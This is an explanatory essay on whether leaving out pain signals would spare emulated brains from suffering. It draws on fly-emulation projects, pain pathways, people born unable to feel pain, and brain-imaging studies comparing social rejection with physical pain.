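# Suffering without nociception in emulated brains

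## What would it mean to remove nociception from an emulated brain?

Whole brain emulation is the project of copying a particular brain, animal or human, into software that works as the brain did. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) uses a description by the philosopher and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in which engineers would scan the brain's structure in detail, build a software model of its physiology and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, its parts will interact in essentially the way the original's parts did. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses this condition to distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal dynamics.

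If an emulated brain can suffer, its makers have some duty to prevent that suffering, and one proposal is to leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Nobody knows whether an emulation could feel anything. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, whose doubts Chomanski summarises, points out that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. In that case, software that copies only neurons and their connections might behave just like a mouse and feel nothing. What follows assumes that an emulation might be able to feel.

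### Where emulation stands

No one has emulated a mouse or a person. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation must at least cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections (a connectome), distinguish cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Complete connectomes exist for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. A mouse brain has about 70 million, and the largest piece densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, less than 0.25% of the brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

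The best-known attempt so far is a virtual fly that the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed in a video in March 2026. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust settles on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in identified sensory neurons and updates a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons (the cells that carry commands from brain to body) and moves the body accordingly. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly the few they used drive the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking.

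Eon's fly model largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning. Eon describes its senses as taste, smell, touch and vision, but does not mention nociceptors, the neurons that detect damage. In this limited sense, the fly already runs without nociception. It does have neurons for bitter tastes, which flies avoid, and in the version without a body, a looming shape activates the neurons that trigger escape.

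Neuroscientists objected when Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes one reply. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Since a worm's wiring can be trained to make a fly's body walk, a walking fly is weak evidence that the fly's own wiring is responsible. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the objection to the word "uploaded" and told the magazine that the model is not a full copy of a fly.

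The argument resurfaced in September, when the Janelia Research Campus and Google released the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, puts it at 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Within weeks the public had used it to build hundreds of demonstrations, including simulated flies that played the rhythm game Beat Saber and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and reported that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

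Mineault describes a connectome as a matrix whose entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, sometimes with a sign for excitation or inhibition. It does not contain the exact strength of a synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. The simplest fly models give every neuron the same properties and multiply every synapse count by one constant. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The missing data are enough to establish the first conclusion, but the second also depends on some view of what consciousness requires. Hardly anyone in this debate seems to think these models are close to being conscious, though. Webb doubts that the models feel anything, but worries that people who get used to treating a fly's connectome as a toy may treat a cat's the same way.

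### Sandberg's virtual painkillers

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. The rule, as quoted by BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original "and treat it correspondingly". Contrary evidence can override this assumption. For example, Sandberg told Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest a poor copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest a lack of consciousness, though he found that case more worrying.

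Sandberg compares pinching the tail of a laboratory rat with pinching the tail of an emulated one. The laboratory rat squeals and runs, and the rules on animal research forbid pinching it without good reason. By the principle of analogy, it is just as suspect to reach into a simulated cage with virtual reality gloves and pinch the emulated rat. But the experimenter has an option with the emulated rat that isn't available with the real one. "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain," Sandberg said, and he thought the result might be far better than any real painkiller.

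Removing nociception is appealing because it looks simple. In a model built on a connectome, it amounts to setting the connection A<sub>ij</sub> to zero wherever *j* is a nociceptor. If the engineers have copied only the brain, there may be no nociceptors to delete, because they lie outside it. The engineers have to write the incoming signals into the program, and can leave out the nociceptive ones.

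Ars Technica's writer objected that this proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. The objection is right about the painkiller, though it leaves open how much suffering the painkiller would not prevent. It would be unfair as a criticism of Sandberg's ethics as a whole. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also asked for a high quality of life for virtual animals and raised the possibility that their surroundings might bore them.

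The proposal is also ambiguous. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests either virtual painkillers or "leaving out pain systems from the simulations", while Ars Technica writes of bypassing the brain's pain centres. These operations would act on different parts of the nervous system and leave the animal in different states.

### From the tail to the cortex

When someone pinches a living mouse's tail, the first cells to respond are the nociceptors, which turn intense pressure, heat or chemical irritation into electrical impulses. Their endings lie in the skin, and their cell bodies sit in clusters beside the spinal cord. Two kinds of fibre carry most of these impulses. *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception* gives speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second for the thinly insulated A-delta fibres and 0.5 to 2 metres per second for the uninsulated C fibres. Over ten centimetres,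 the fast signal takes three to five milliseconds and the slow one takes 50 to 200.

Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, which is the first relay. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes a network of local neurons there that excites and inhibits incoming signals, and the balance determines what is sent on to the brain. Inflammation or nerve injury can upset that balance, so that a pinch hurts more than it should or a light touch hurts. One mechanism is a loss of separation between nociceptive signals and others.

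Deleting only the nociceptors may not be enough to prevent pain. If the engineers scanned a mouse with an old nerve injury, including its spinal cord, the emulation might inherit a dorsal horn in which ordinary touch neurons can drive the pain pathway. Stroking the tail could then hurt the emulated mouse even though it has no nociceptors. It would be safer to remove the next stage of the pathway, the projection neurons that carry the dorsal horn's output upwards. *Gabapentinoids‐duloxetine combination therapy for chronic pain* places the main ones in layers I and V of the dorsal horn.

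From there the signal travels along several parallel routes, which *The causal efficacy of consciousness* sorts by function. The spinothalamic tract runs to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the somatosensory cortex, which registers where the pinch is, how strong it is and whether it burns, aches or stabs. A second group of routes, chiefly the spinoparabrachial pathway, passes through the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem to the hypothalamus, the amygdala (important in fear), the insula (a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body) and the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. These regions produce the aversion and the urge to get away. Other signals trigger reflexes that make the mouse startle, stop what it was doing and turn its head towards its tail.

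Assigning the sensation of pain to one tract and its unpleasantness to another is a little too neat. *The Locus Coeruleus in Chronic Pain* attributes unpleasantness to a tract through the brainstem's reticular formation and the medial thalamus, while *Gabapentinoids‐duloxetine combination therapy* associates much the same tract with diffuse, hard-to-locate pain. The two descriptions may well be compatible. It does seem secure that the routes run in parallel and separate after the dorsal horn. A cut at or before the dorsal horn's output silences all of them, whereas a change higher up can affect one without affecting the others.

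### Nociception, pain and suffering

Everything up to this point is nociception, the nervous system's activity in response to a damaging or threatening stimulus, which can occur in an animal under anaesthetic. Pain is an experience, and the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) distinguishes it from nociception. The IASP currently defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies actual or potential tissue damage or resembles an experience that does (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*).

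The second half of that definition is new, and it happens to suit emulations. The 1979 wording covered experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to exclude anyone who could not describe their experience. The task force that revised it wanted to include newborn babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals. An emulated mouse has no tissue to damage and cannot talk, but if its experience resembles that of a mouse with a pinched tail, the new definition counts the experience as pain.

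A note to the definition states that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. Nor can we safely infer from a lack of such activity that there is no pain, since people report pain when no one can find any damage, and disease or injury of the sensory system can itself cause pain. Sandberg warned in his interview with Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. If the damage affected the sensory pathways, an emulation might be in pain without any input from its nociceptors.

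Suffering is broader than pain and harder to define. Other writers most often start from the account of a physician, Cassell (1982), who described it in *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* as "severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person". His main case is a 35-year-old sculptor with breast cancer that had spread. She had severe pain, but she also suffered from losing strength in the hand she worked with, from what the treatment did to her looks, and from dread of each new day. Cassell also met patients who writhed with kidney stones but said they were not suffering, because they knew what the pain was. One woman managed the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine when she thought it was sciatica, but needed far more once she learned that it was cancer. He concluded that a person can suffer without physical pain, and even without any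 symptoms.

Cassell's account of suffering applies directly to a human emulation, since an uploaded sculptor without nociceptors could still grieve for her hands. It fits a mouse poorly, because Cassell held that suffering requires a concern with the future and a self whose integrity is at stake, and it is doubtful that a mouse has either in his sense. Tate and Pearlman (2019), in *What we mean when we talk about suffering*, raise a different objection, that his model is obscure and misses important features of the experience. For comparing species, it is better to define suffering more plainly as a felt state that is bad for the one who has it, whether or not it involves pain. By that definition, a mouse that is badly frightened or desperate for air suffers, whether or not it has any concern with the future.

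### Two ways to spare the mouse

One intervention is input removal, in which the program literally leaves out the signals from the nociceptors, or from their first relays in the dorsal horn, before they reach the emulated brain. When the gloved hand closes on the emulated mouse's tail, the mouse may feel the touch, since touch has its own neurons, but it does not squeal or pull away. The somatosensory cortex receives no signal that the pressure is harmful, and no signal arrives along the parabrachial route to make the pressure unpleasant.

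The other is affective dampening, which lets the signals in but alters the brain regions that make them unpleasant. The mouse should still detect the pinch, locate it and flick its tail away. If the alteration works, the mouse minds the pinch less or not at all. Ordinary painkillers already do some of this. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* reviews experiments in which researchers activated mu-opioid receptors, through which morphine mainly acts, in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats. The rats responded to touch, heat and pressure as before, but injured rats came to prefer the place where they had received the treatment. Such a preference is the usual sign that an animal found something rewarding or felt relief.

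Researchers also tried the opposite manipulation. They blocked opioid receptors in the same region and then relieved the rats' pain with a non-opioid treatment. The abnormal sensitivity to touch still went away, but the rats no longer sought out the place where they had received relief. Destroying the cells that carry the receptors had a similar effect. These rats still preferred places associated with cocaine, so they had not simply lost the ability to learn about rewards. A rat's choice of place is indirect evidence of what it feels, but it is still good evidence that the reaction to a stimulus and the badness of it can change independently.

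Input removal takes away the warning along with the pain, and it makes the emulation useless for testing new painkillers, one of the jobs people have in mind for virtual animals. Affective dampening would keep the warning and much of the emulation's scientific use, but it is much harder to build. Zeroing a column of a matrix requires only a list of nociceptors. Copying the effect of an opioid requires knowing which cells in the cingulate carry the receptor and what the receptor does to them, and a wiring diagram contains neither. Zanichelli and colleagues mention newer kinds of microscopy that can label molecules as well as map connections, and an emulation with this sort of painkiller would need something similar.

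Input removal and affective dampening differ most in which kinds of suffering they could reduce. Input removal affects only nociceptive input. The amygdala, insula and anterior cingulate still receive all their other inputs, so a mouse that cannot feel a pinch may still be terrified of the hand. Affective dampening acts on the regions where those inputs meet, so it might also make fear or breathlessness easier to bear, but only if the same cells make them unpleasant. The rat experiments tested pain and cocaine, not fear or breathlessness.

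## Do people without nociceptive input still suffer?

People born unable to feel pain are the closest natural test of removing nociceptive input. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) estimates that about one person in a million has the condition. Affected children bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and break bones, usually without complaint. Surprisingly few researchers have studied whether these children grow up unusually untroubled, but the evidence suggests that they do not, and so that nociception is not the main source of human suffering.

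### Where the signal stops

In one of the most common forms of congenital insensitivity to pain, a person inherits two faulty copies of the gene for Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nociceptors and helps them fire and pass on their signals. Human Disease Genes' *SCN9A* reports that people with this condition feel no pain from burns, fractures or labour and have no sense of smell, but that their touch, temperature sense and intelligence are normal.

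Researchers disagree about where the pain signal stops when the sodium channel Nav1.7 is missing. McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, recorded from 38 thin nerve fibres in three people without the channel. They found fibres that respond to temperature and light touch, but no nociceptors. MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021), in *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, recorded from living mice whose sensory neurons lacked the channel, and found that the nociceptors still responded to heat and pinching much as usual. The signal failed at the nociceptors' endings in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where the body's own opioids suppressed transmitter release. The dispute matters little for an emulation, because removing the input covers both cases.

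The rest of the pathway seems to work. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, gave a woman without Nav1.7 naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. On naloxone she detected 80% of painfully hot stimuli, compared with none without it, and she also mentioned pain in a leg she had fractured several times. When MacDonald and colleagues later tried naloxone on two men, it made heat much more painful for one and had no apparent effect on the other. At least in the people who responded, the brain could evidently produce pain once signals reached it.

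The match with input removal is imperfect. These people lack Nav1.7 in every cell, including those in the thalamus, the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala where it normally occurs, so their brains are also slightly altered. But MacDonald's mice lost the channel only outside the brain and were still insensitive to pain, which suggests that its loss in the brain doesn't cause the insensitivity. The difference in timing is harder to dismiss, because people with the condition never had the input, whereas an emulation copied from an ordinary adult would have a lifelong history of pain.

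### What they report feeling

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*. They examined and interviewed five adults with PRDM12 mutations, which affect nociceptors. All five said they felt a full range of emotions, including painful ones. The researchers add that people without Nav1.7 also feel emotional pain, but give no data for them. Four of the five adults came from one extended family, and at least two could still feel pain in some parts of the body. The researchers report the emotional findings in one sentence of a paper mostly about injuries, infections and eye damage.

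Other reports offer only limited evidence. Schon and colleagues think that people with the condition probably still cry when they are upset. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a report on new Nav1.7 mutations, describes a five-year-old British girl who ignores her injuries but gets upset at the sight of blood. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, pain-insensitive patients also feel distress when they look at pictures of bodily damage. Their distress may arise differently from other people's, since *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* cites evidence that they use extra prefrontal regions when they see someone else in pain.

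Steven Pete, an American born with the condition, told MEL Magazine that he feels emotional pain, and that his brother, who also had the condition, took his own life. In *The man who can't feel pain*, Pete explains that his brother loved hunting and fishing, and that doctors had told him a back injury would put him in a wheelchair within a year. A relative's interview can't establish why someone killed himself, but it is hard to believe that Pete's brother did not suffer. Pete himself would refuse the ability to feel pain if someone offered it. He has arthritis and many old injuries, and expects that he would hurt all the time, so the lack of nociceptive input clearly spares him a great deal.

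These accounts make it very likely that sadness and distress survive without nociception, but they don't show how much of either a pain-free person feels compared with anyone else. The largest gap in the evidence concerns fear. A child who has never felt pain might learn to fear fewer things, or might fear injury more because no pain warns of it. Interviews cannot settle this, and systematic measurements of fear, anxiety or depression in people without Nav1.7 are hard to find.

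### A headache after a death

One patient's bereavement is better documented. Danziger and Willer (2005), in *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient*, describe a 32-year-old shop assistant who had been insensitive to pain since birth, probably because she lacked most of her nociceptive fibres. She had burned both buttocks by sitting on a radiator, had her teeth drilled without anaesthetic, and given birth twice without pain. When doctors asked about past pain, she could remember only one episode, a tension-type headache.

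The pain was a headache that began three weeks after her younger brother died suddenly in a car accident, when she was anxious and emotionally overwhelmed. It felt like an enormous weight on top of her head, and it hurt so much that she could not concentrate at work. Aspirin and paracetamol did not relieve it. The pain eased after a few days and was gone within two weeks. Her general practitioner attributed it to an anxious reaction to the death.

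Danziger and Willer interviewed her two years later and considered other explanations. She might have learned to use the word "pain" from people who knew what it meant, or reinterpreted her distress afterwards as something physical. The headache might also have coincided with her grief by chance. But her doctor had recorded the headache when it happened, and her description met the standard criteria for a tension-type headache. They conclude that grief can sometimes become physical pain without input from peripheral nociceptors.

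That conclusion depends on how complete her insensitivity was. Some pain-insensitive patients have had toothache, and two developed severe headaches after a lumbar puncture. Doctors usually attribute such headaches to traction on blood vessels inside the skull. These patients may have had a few working nociceptors in the head. Danziger and Willer doubt that she had any there, because she once burned her scalp badly in a hot shower without noticing. They also cite patients who began having headaches only after surgeons placed electrodes deep in the brainstem, so a headache can apparently start in the brain.

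A woman who had felt no pain in 30 years was distraught when her brother died. Even if a few surviving nociceptors contributed to the headache, they aren't needed to explain her grief.

### Pinpricks in a scanner

Brain scans are another way to study what remains without nociception. When something hurts, the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate and other regions usually become more active. Researchers have called these regions the "pain matrix", and some have treated activity there as a sign of pain. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested that assumption on two people without Nav1.7 and four controls of similar age.

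Each person received 24 pinpricks on the back of the right hand, from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide that pressed for one second. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pain-free pair rated the intensity of the sensation at 4.6 and the controls rated it at 4.4. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt none. The pain-free pair's pain matrix still responded, and its response did not differ significantly from that of the controls, either across the whole matrix or in its main regions.

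Tor Wager, a neuroscientist then at the University of Colorado, objected in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the study had never isolated the part of the controls' brain activity that related to pain, and so had no basis for measuring a difference. He thought the researchers should have increased the strength of the stimulus and compared how brain activity rose in each group. Wager thinks that particular patterns within the matrix are specific to pain, even if the regions are not. Büchel, Geuter and Sprenger criticised the method of comparison in a letter to the journal, and Salomons and colleagues replied in the same issue. The study was also small, with groups of two and four people, so a real difference could easily go undetected.

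A later scanning study partly supports Wager. McDermott and colleagues put capsaicin, the burning ingredient of chillies, on the skin of one man without Nav1.7 and then heated the skin. Twelve healthy controls found this intensely painful, but he reported neither pain nor unpleasantness. The controls' scans matched a pattern that Wager and others had developed to predict how much pain a person feels. His scans did not match it, although blood flow still rose in his anterior cingulate.

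The two studies are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. Salomons and colleagues only need to show that the regions can respond when nobody is in pain, and they probably did. André Mouraux, a neuroscientist in Belgium who was not involved, said he would be cautious if theirs were the only evidence, but his own group had found similar responses to painful and painless stimuli in healthy people. People who feel no pain therefore still have the regions that normally make pain unpleasant, and those regions still respond to other things. This doesn't show that the two people suffered when the pin touched them, and they said it did not hurt. Anyone monitoring an emulation would likewise be wrong to treat cingulate activity as proof of distress.

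### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron's case looks similar at first. At 66, she had a bone removed from the base of her thumb, an operation that is normally very painful afterwards, and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she had a long history of painless cuts and burns, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it.

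Cameron also seems unusually free of anxiety. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But she often forgot words mid-sentence and mislaid her keys.

Her nociceptors have normal Nav1.7. Habib and colleagues trace her condition to FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabinoids. She has a common variant that weakens the enzyme, and she lacks part of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT, which appears to help regulate FAAH. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four controls, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules.

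This change has wider effects than the loss of Nav1.7 because anandamide also acts in the brain, where it influences anxiety and the fading of fear memories. FAAH-OUT is active both in the brain and in the clusters of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. Mice with the common human variant of FAAH behave less anxiously and learn more quickly that an old threat is no longer dangerous. One chemical change can therefore weaken pain and fear separately, so Cameron's calm may not result from her lack of pain.

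Cameron's case is limited evidence. She might have been cheerful whatever her genes, and the researchers measured anandamide in her blood, not her brain. Her son inherited the deletion without the common variant and is partly insensitive to pain, but the report does not give his anxiety scores. Drugs that block FAAH have so far failed as painkillers. William Haseltine's *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* describes later work that found raised activity in BDNF, a gene linked to mood, so anandamide may be only part of the explanation. The contrast between Cameron and people who lack Nav1.7 rests on her single case and a few interviews with them, without matching questionnaires.

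Cameron's case is still the best human hint that changing the brain's chemistry could reduce several kinds of suffering, whereas removing nociceptive input reduces only one. But Cameron still experienced some kinds of suffering, such as two days of vomiting after a single dose of morphine.

### Pain that outlasts its input

Removing nociceptive input may not eliminate even pain. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a 37-year-old woman without Nav1.7 who broke her pelvis, probably during a painless labour, and did not find out for two months. Bleeding around the fractures had pressed on a nerve root. She then developed constant buzzing and electric shocks in her legs, and a squeezing in her pelvis when she walked, and she still had these symptoms six years later.

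She had little practice describing pain, and never called these sensations sharp or burning. But she said her hip "hurt" and went to a pain clinic for help, which suggests that she found the sensations unpleasant. Wheeler and colleagues diagnosed neuropathic pain, which is caused by damage to the nervous system. They do not know how it arose without Nav1.7. The case shows that losing this channel does not rule out pain. It leaves open whether her brain was producing the pain alone, because some of her nerve fibres may have carried pain signals by another route.

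Phantom limb pain is the more familiar example. Most people who lose an arm or a leg still feel it, and many feel pain in it, such as a cramp in fingers that no longer exist. Some of this pain still depends on input from the cut nerves, which can fire spontaneously. Anaesthetic injected near the cell bodies of those nerves, close to the spinal cord, relieves some amputees for a while. Neurons in the spinal cord and brain may also become overexcitable when they stop receiving their normal signals.

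Central pain is harder to attribute to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. A stroke that damages the thalamus or the pathways leading to it can cause burning pain on one side of the body, often where the person can no longer feel heat or a pinprick properly. The pain may take weeks or months to appear. Some people with a severed spinal cord feel pain in their legs, although signals from the legs can no longer travel up the cord to the brain. Not every such case is proof, because a few fibres sometimes survive an injury that looks complete, but the injured nervous system can evidently generate pain that no stimulus in the legs explains.

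Like these patients and unlike Steven Pete, an emulation copied from an adult and started without any body signals would have a brain that grew up with a body and then lost contact with it. Deleting the nociceptors does not stop neurons further up the pathway from exciting one another. If the software also copies how neurons adjust their sensitivity when input falls, pain could develop after the emulation has been running for some time. An emulation could also inherit central pain or an old nerve injury from the person it was copied from.

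An emulated brain without nociceptive input would not necessarily develop phantom pain. Many amputees and most stroke survivors never develop lasting pain of this kind. In those who do, the injury involved torn or dying cells, inflammation and bursts of abnormal firing, and deleting a signal in software causes no such damage. Leaving out only the nociceptive signals would also be less disruptive than cutting off all input from the body, because touch and the sense of limb position would continue. As a precaution, engineers could keep supplying the signals that a healthy body sends at rest, so that the brain never had to interpret missing input from a limb it remembers.

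## Do social pain and physical pain use the same brain mechanisms?

People in many cultures describe rejection and loss in words for injury, such as a broken heart or hurt feelings. *Social Pain and the Brain* (Eisenberger, 2015) argues that social pain (the distress of rejection, exclusion, separation or bereavement) depends on some of the same brain regions that make physical pain unpleasant. Young mammals depend almost completely on their carers, so evolution may have adapted an existing system that signals injury to signal separation too.

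Two decades of brain scanning have weakened, but not quite refuted, the theory that social and physical pain share brain mechanisms. Physical pain and rejection can activate the same regions, but probably through largely different patterns of neural activity. Input removal would not stop social pain either way, so the dispute matters more for affective dampening, which might also reduce social pain if the mechanisms are shared.

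### Left out of a ball game

The theory became famous through an experiment reported in *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003). Each participant lay in a scanner and played Cyberball, a computer game in which players toss a virtual ball to one another. Participants believed that the other two players were people in scanners elsewhere, but a program controlled both. According to Scientific American, the participants were 13 college students.

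In the first scan the participants only watched the game, because the researchers told them a technical fault had delayed their connection. In the second they played. In the third they received seven throws, and then the other players left them out for about 45 more throws.

The study used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate was more active during exclusion than during play, and most active in the people who reported the most distress. At one point in the region, the correlation between activity and reported distress was 0.88. The anterior insula also became more active during exclusion, but its activity did not correlate with distress. Part of the right prefrontal cortex was more active in people who felt less distressed. Eisenberger and colleagues suggested that this prefrontal area reduces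 distress by acting on the cingulate, as they thought it did in physical pain.

The correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress is probably too high. It was measured at places in the brain picked because activity there tracked distress, which tends to exaggerate the correlation, especially with 13 people. Everyone also had the scans in the same order, with a single period of exclusion, because anyone who had already been left out might expect it to happen again.

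The dorsal cingulate was also more active when people watched the game than when they played. Eisenberger and her colleagues took this to mean that the brain registers exclusion even when there is an innocent reason for it. But they had not asked how people felt while watching, because the question would have undermined the cover story, so the region may have been responding to something other than distress. They doubted that attention explained the difference, because playing should demand more attention than watching.

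### Photographs of former partners

Being left out of a ball game by two strangers is a mild rejection, so Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011) studied a stronger one in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*. They recruited people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up and scanned their brains while they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected. They also scanned the same people while they felt physical pain.

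Rejection and physical pain both activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which support the sensory side of pain. The researchers compared these locations with a database of more than 500 published studies. At the most predictive location, 88% of the studies that reported activity were studies of physical pain (the positive predictive value). Rejection therefore seemed to share some of pain's bodily quality as well as its unpleasantness.

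Eisenberger was more cautious about the sensory regions. She noted that nothing strikes the body during a rejection, so it is unclear where the sensory information would come from. Another reason for caution is that the pain matrix of the people without Nav1.7 responded to pinpricks that did not hurt.

### How one region can do two jobs

A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes a few millimetres wide that each contain a great many neurons. Researchers usually test whether a voxel or region is more active in one condition than in another. Pain and rejection can both increase activity in the same voxel or region while relying on different neurons. The dorsal cingulate, for instance, has some neurons that respond to painful stimuli and others that respond to expected rewards or mental effort.

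Multivariate pattern analysis looks at how activity is spread across voxels. Imagine a region with only four. Physical pain produces activity of 3, 3, 1 and 1, while rejection produces 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average is 2 in both cases, so an analysis of the average cannot tell them apart. A pattern classifier instead gives each voxel a weight, multiplies the voxel's activity by it and adds up the results:

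score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>x<sub>4</sub>

A classifier with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 gives pain a score of 4 and rejection a score of 0. Weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 reverse those scores. The correlation between the two sets of weights is zero, so each classifier detects one state and does not respond to the other. In a real study, a computer learns weights for thousands of voxels from some people's scans, and the researchers test them on other people's scans.

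Two states could produce similar patterns without using the same neurons, because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Reliably different patterns do imply that the underlying neural activity differs, though some neurons could still take part in both states.

### Separate patterns for heat and heartbreak

*Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) used this method on 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up and felt intensely rejected. Data from 40 of them came from the 2011 study. In the rejection task, participants spent 15 seconds looking at a photograph of their former partner while thinking about the break-up, or at a photograph of a close friend while thinking about a good time together. In the pain task, a device on the left forearm became either painfully hot or pleasantly warm.

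People rated the two experiences about equally bad, giving the heat an average of 4.07 on a five-point scale and the former partner 4.28. But when they described their thoughts about the former partner, only 10% of their negative emotional words expressed pain, compared with 40% for sadness and 23% for anger.

Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to detect physical pain and another to detect rejection. They tested both on 59 of the participants, each time excluding the person being tested from the training data. The pain classifier distinguished painful heat from warmth with 92% accuracy, and the rejection classifier distinguished the former partner from the friend with 80% accuracy. When they applied each classifier to the other task, both were 59% accurate, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between the two classifiers' weights was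 −0.04.

The classifiers' failure to transfer is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks, because the training made that failure more likely. The researchers taught the pain classifier to separate painful heat from everything else, including the photographs of former partners, and trained the rejection classifier the same way. A classifier that relied on general unpleasantness would have done badly in training. They chose this method to find what was specific to each state.

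Their other analyses are more convincing because they compared each state only with its own control. In the dorsal cingulate, the anterior insula and the two sensory regions from the 2011 study, the activity pattern for heat versus warmth did not correlate significantly with the pattern for former partner versus friend. Small classifiers within these regions could recognise both states, but a classifier trained on one did not work on the other. Classifiers did transfer in several places outside the core pain regions, including the striatum and the posterior cingulate. Woo and colleagues suspect that these places handle functions such as memory, motivation and thinking about other people.

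They also examined scans of 91 other people at rest. When activity in the dorsal cingulate resembled the pain pattern, it tended to rise and fall with activity in the thalamus, the posterior insula and parts of the midbrain. When it resembled the rejection pattern, it was more closely linked to the lateral prefrontal cortex and to regions that people use to think about other minds. Two different networks appear to overlap in the dorsal cingulate.

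This is good evidence that pain and rejection are mostly separate, but it doesn't exclude a small overlap. The confidence interval for each 59% score ran from 47% to 72%, so rejection might activate the pain pattern weakly. The scanner could also miss a modest number of shared neurons. Still, Ethan Kross and Tor Wager signed both the 2011 paper and this one, which gives up their earlier interpretation. The team reached a different conclusion because it analysed the data more finely, not because it added 20 participants.

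### Eisenberger's defence

Besides brain scans, Eisenberger's evidence for shared mechanisms includes drugs that seem to affect both kinds of pain, the pain-insensitive woman who had a headache after her brother died, and the effects of brain damage. Some patients with damage to the dorsal cingulate or insula can still say where a pain is, but it no longer bothers them. After surgeons deliberately destroyed part of the cingulate, some patients also became less shy and less concerned about other people's opinions. Infant animals with cingulate damage cry less when separated from their mothers, and electrically stimulating the region can set off the same cries.

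Lesion studies can show that a brain region is necessary, whereas scans show only that it is active. But a lesion destroys all the neurons in the region. If the neurons for physical pain and separation distress sit side by side, removing the region will weaken both, even if they have no neurons in common. The lesion studies are therefore much stronger evidence for a shared location than for a shared mechanism.

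Critics have also argued that exclusion activates the dorsal cingulate because it is surprising. One experiment found that the dorsal part responded to violated expectations and the ventral (lower) part to social acceptance. In a 2015 editorial, *Meta-analytic evidence for the role of the anterior cingulate cortex*, Eisenberger replied that two later studies controlled carefully for surprise and still found a dorsal response to rejection. Surprise may contribute, but it probably does not explain every positive result.

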